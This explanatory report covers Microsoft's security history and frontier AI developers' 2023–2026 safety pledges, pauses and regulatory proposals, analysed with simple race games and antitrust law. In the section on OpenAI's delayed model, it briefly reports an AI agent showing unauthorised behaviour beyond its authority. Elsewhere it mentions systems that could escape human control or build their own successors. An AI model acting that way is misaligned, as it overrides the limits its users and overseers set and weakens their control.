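Some of the techniques were much easier to adopt than the whole programme. Microsoft made a common type of attack much harder by adding an option to its compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program. Lipner said that programmers only had to turn the option on, and that the loss of speed was inconsequential. Threat models and independent reviews, by contrast, take skilled people's time on every product, even with a published guide.

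### Decline and repair at Microsoft

In 2015 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, insisted that the company had regained its credibility in security (Reisinger, 2015). But in 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials using a signing key that Microsoft should already have retired.

In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board said the company had drifted away from Gates's memo.

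A change in Microsoft's business may be part of the explanation. The SDL began as a way to write safer software for customers to install. Microsoft now also runs software for them in its cloud, where a mishandled key can compromise security even if the code is well written. But the board criticised the company's priorities as well as its technical controls. These customers were unlikely to leave, as in 2002, so Microsoft could neglect security for some time before its business suffered.

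Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the board reported. By April 2025 it had put in work equal to 34,000 engineers for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is 22 times the labour of the 2002 halt. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* had already rejected Microsoft's claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because this time the company kept developing its main products. Measured by hours worked, the claim looks sound, at least against Microsoft's own past. But a company that adds security staff while continuing to release features avoids the choice between the two that Gates told his employees to make.

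Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes the Secure Future Initiative as a way to build security into the company's culture, governance and engineering. It also warns that attackers now use frontier AI models to find and exploit flaws faster than they could by hand, which leaves Microsoft less time to fix the ones it missed.

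## AI developers' pause pledges and delays, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft halted work on Windows when no rival was close enough to take its customers. Frontier AI developers do have close rivals, yet in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026 because of what competitors might do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have still delayed models since, which gives some evidence about when a developer will slow down alone.

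### The pledge and what replaced it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set out the safeguards each level needed. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage in which the company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outgrew its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

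*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by somebody who pushed for the pledge's removal, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. The company had already let a smaller promise lapse. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with third-level protections, the policy gave capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

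Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pledge in February. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

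Three narrower commitments replaced the pledge, all of which depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
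| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. The last commitment makes diffusion a formal policy. It covers the safeguards that would probably spread anyway, because they burden a developer that copies them no more than the one that adopted them first.

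No commitment covers the case in which Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. This case is likely, since Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The threshold for a "highly capable" model is also high. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

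The July version keeps the exact wording of the condition about a lead. It also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but every company has that freedom, so stating it adds little. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open withdrawal to a silent breach later.

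OpenAI had given itself a similar exception ten months earlier. Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said more vaguely that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

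OpenAI's clause does require a public announcement, and it applies only after a rival has acted. But if each developer promises only to be slightly more careful than the least careful developer, the least careful developer still determines how much protection everyone gets.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows when such clauses make sense. Two developers each decide whether to adopt a costly safety measure, such as a pause, without knowing what the other will do. In this invented example, each gets 1 if both adopt, because the world is safer and neither falls behind, and each gets 0 if neither does. A developer that adopts alone gets −3, because it loses business while its rival's model remains dangerous. The outcome depends on how much a developer gains by not adopting when its rival does.

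| Payoff to one developer | If the rival adopts | If the rival holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting | 1 | −3 |
| Holding out, when a lead is worth a lot | 4 | 0 |
| Holding out, when a lead is worth little | 0.5 | 0 |

When a lone holdout gets 4, holding out is always better, because it yields 4 rather than 1 if the rival pauses and 0 rather than −3 if the rival holds out. Both developers therefore hold out and get 0, although both would prefer to pause and get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Verification can't solve it, because a developer that knows for certain that its rival has paused still gains 3 by holding out. A fine of more than 3 for holding out would solve it, because pausing would then be better whatever the rival does.

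When a lone holdout gets only 0.5, each developer prefers to adopt as long as the other does too. This is an assurance game, and the problem is trust. If a developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability *q*, adopting pays when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−3) > q × 0.5

which means that *q* must exceed 6/7, or about 86%. A developer that is 60% sure of its rival will hold out, even though both want the same result. Inspectors who can raise that figure to 95% change its decision without any fine.

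Additional rivals make this harder. If a developer has four rivals, treats their decisions as independent, and suffers the full loss of 3 when even one holds out, it must be about 96% sure of each to be 86% sure of all four. With a single rival, reducing the loss from adopting alone from 3 to 1 lowers the required confidence to 67%. Short delays that a developer can call off are therefore easier to start than open-ended ones.

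Developers can have reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose that each can see what the other did, and both stop cooperating for good once either cheats. Cheating gains 4 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating gains 1 in every round. Cooperating is the better choice if the chance of another round is above 75%. But a developer that expects its next model to build its own successors may think the next round will settle the race, in which case the prospect of future cooperation gives it no reason to cooperate now.

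Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that many companies would prefer to be careful if others were, so trust and outside oversight could do much to keep them careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is more pessimistic. In its model, precautions slow each team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams and more hostility between them increase the danger. So does better information about capabilities, because teams that know they are close have more reason to cut precautions. This suggests being careful about what inspectors reveal, since proof that a rival has kept its safeguards may help, but news that it is two weeks behind may do harm.

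### The Astra and Anthropic delays

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, on 28 September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. Businesses would not want an agent that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back whatever its rivals did. It also lost only one release and kept its place in the market. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, was soon looking ahead to version 6.2.

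Anthropic's delay is a harder test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, unlike OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack.

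According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

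Much of this protects Anthropic itself. A thief who copied its weights could use a model that cost a great deal to train, so guarding them benefits the company more directly than a filter against biological weapons does. The theft would also endanger other people, since the thief could run the model without safeguards. But the private benefit helps explain why Anthropic went ahead without waiting for anyone else.

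Google's recent releases are poor evidence that it is the lone holdout. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. All four came out before Amodei's announcement, so they cannot have been a response to it. They show only that Google was selling models, as Anthropic was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google's schedule for pretraining over the winter would be a better test, but outsiders cannot see it.

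With the payoffs above, neither version of the game predicts that a developer would pause while expecting its rivals to continue. Anthropic did so for at least six weeks. The most likely reasons are that a short delay lowers the payoff by far less than 3, that better security was worth having anyway, and that the company's leaders care about more than profit. None of these reasons would necessarily support a year-long pause.

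### What the delays cost

Anthropic's prospectus, in a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It also disclosed on 26 October that the company had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Writing in thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as promising to admit embedded evaluators on its own but treating the rest of its plan for slowing the industry as something all developers must do together. He adds that the company's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

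In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished the first version of Claude and chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars and notes that a race began anyway. This is the clearest case of a developer holding back and a competitor taking the market, though nobody can know whether an earlier chatbot from a startup of about 50 people would have been as successful as ChatGPT.

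In 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote on X, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic could absorb that loss because it was ahead, which is the situation its new policy describes. A developer that was already behind would have fallen further behind.

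METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

Nobody has published a measurement of the lost revenue, but a rough estimate is possible. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, all of that growth depended on new models, and the delay pushed every later model back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay. At the third quarter's level of $16.8bn, that is a loss of $2.6bn a quarter. The actual loss is probably much lower, because customers also buy more of the models already on sale and the company may make up some of the time.

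The cost of OpenAI's pauses is no easier to estimate. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI has also said that its September pause in training and testing came at a "real competitive cost". Yet Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. The pauses could still have hurt OpenAI's revenue, because customers pay for models that a developer finished months ago, so any loss from a pause in training should appear in later quarters.

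WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed its delay. They had known about a delay since October, and Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day. The price was also unsettled. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, down from the $2 trillion it reached on its first day of trading less than two weeks earlier. At most, the rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed by the delay.

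### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei does not want to stop AI development, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants a law that slows all American frontier developers together. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

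1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block those that are too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.
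5. Regulators would block the training or release of models that cross a capability threshold before safety and security have improved enough.

The speed limit is the most novel element. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, which would give people time to study the new model. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control.

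In the game, a law of this kind works in both versions because it can impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from holding out, and because each developer then knows that its rivals face the same rule. It would also remove much of R, the competitive loss in the adoption rule. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Chinese developers would not have to wait, and Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of theirs. If every day of waiting were a day lost, a 60- to 90-day rule would use up a third to half of a six-month lead, and the developer would have to wait again after its next big advance. The real loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, but it would grow as AI did more of the research.

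### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want evolving limits on how far AI can surpass people. They argue that a system could become capable enough to escape human control even if it was designed to act as people intend. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

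To define thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the tokens that actually occur probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

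Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it for any language model, even before the model has learned to do useful work. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had presented the idea a week earlier, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The article adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from internal code, and that the proposal includes no designated verifier and no penalty for breaking a limit.

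OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This describes an assurance game. Shared thresholds would address the uncertainty if somebody trustworthy checked compliance. But if the payoff for a lead is as high as 4 in the game, an agreement without penalties would fail even if everybody could see who had broken it.

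OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity scores over time despite their commercial sensitivity. Under the assumptions of *Racing to the Precipice*, doing so could increase the danger by showing rivals how close they are. Publishing evidence about monitoring and safeguards with each score would reduce that problem, because rivals would learn about OpenAI's precautions as well as its progress.

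Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure. Under both plans, developers should prove their safeguards before crossing a threshold. Amodei wants regulators to have the final say, while OpenAI relies on standards that developers agree among themselves, although Altman has also welcomed a federal framework.

### Protecting incumbents, or too little protection

Some critics think that such rules would mainly protect the companies proposing them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objected to Amodei's November essay on similar grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that only developers with large legal teams could comply, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut out competitors. He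 also objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

The objection about officials is serious. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, and a permanent power to block models would be open to political abuse. The charge of self-interest is harder to assess. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small companies, but a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would hardly affect a startup building video tools, and would hold back the leader most. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. They could be sincere and still gain from the rules, since a law that slows everybody would spare Anthropic the disadvantage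 of slowing down alone.

Others think the measures are far too weak. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports and testing but doubts that either would constrain developers much, because a developer could satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. The answer would clarify whether Amodei rejects a long pause because others would cheat or because he would not want one even if they all complied.

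Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The embedded evaluators could in principle check the dates, but the public would then depend on what they were willing and able to publish. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

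It is unclear whether the companies have slowed down in any way that users would notice. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite calling for a slowdown. The companies could have delayed pretraining and still released these models, since such a delay affects products that would have appeared months later. But the public has so far had to take most of the slowdown on trust.

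### Is there a race at all?

The case for binding rules is weaker if being first brings little advantage. Albergotti describes Sacks as expecting gradual improvement in a competitive market, with people still supervising most of what AI does. In such a market, a developer that waits six weeks loses some sales but can win them back with its next model. OpenAI says it supports a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner.

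Katja Grace reached a related conclusion from the opposite starting point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She takes the danger very seriously, and argues that developers may not be in an arms race because a company gains nothing by being first to build something it can't control. If developers believed that, the payoff for holding out alone would fall from 4 to something small or negative, and a careful developer would have less reason to fear that a rival would cheat.

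Both arguments depend on what developers believe, and the evidence is mixed. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic considers AI that improves AI too valuable to let others get it first. That resembles the payoff of 4. The delays of 2026 suggest that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI values a few weeks' lead that highly. A lead may therefore be worth little in most months but a great deal when models become able to build their successors, which is when a voluntary pause would matter most.

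### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law would hinder developers that wanted to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output or delay products is a standard example. Businesses harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought this would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for a joint pause, that competition makes AI developers careless, is very close to the one the Court rejected.

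Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for conspiring not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. The government alleged that an agreement about pace had allowed each company to avoid installing better equipment before the others. AI developers that met to decide when a threshold was safe to cross could also choose a standard that suited them all but didn't protect anyone else.

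Competition law still allows developers to publish safety research, lobby together for legislation and take part in open standard-setting. Each can also decide independently to slow down, even if it is watching what the others do. Altman wrote in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law to start giving the public confidence, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. His main example was a step a company can take alone: OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

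Anthropic's clauses about competitors may also avoid the problem, because Anthropic states what it will do if others are careful and leaves them to make their own decisions. In an assurance game, such public promises might be enough if outsiders could confirm that developers were keeping them. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would need a contract with penalties, which antitrust law is most likely to forbid. Congress could exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law or, as Amodei proposes, impose the delay itself, since companies that obey a statutory waiting period are not colluding. Neither measure would bind developers in China, and Altman named international coordination as the clearest case where OpenAI would need a government's help.
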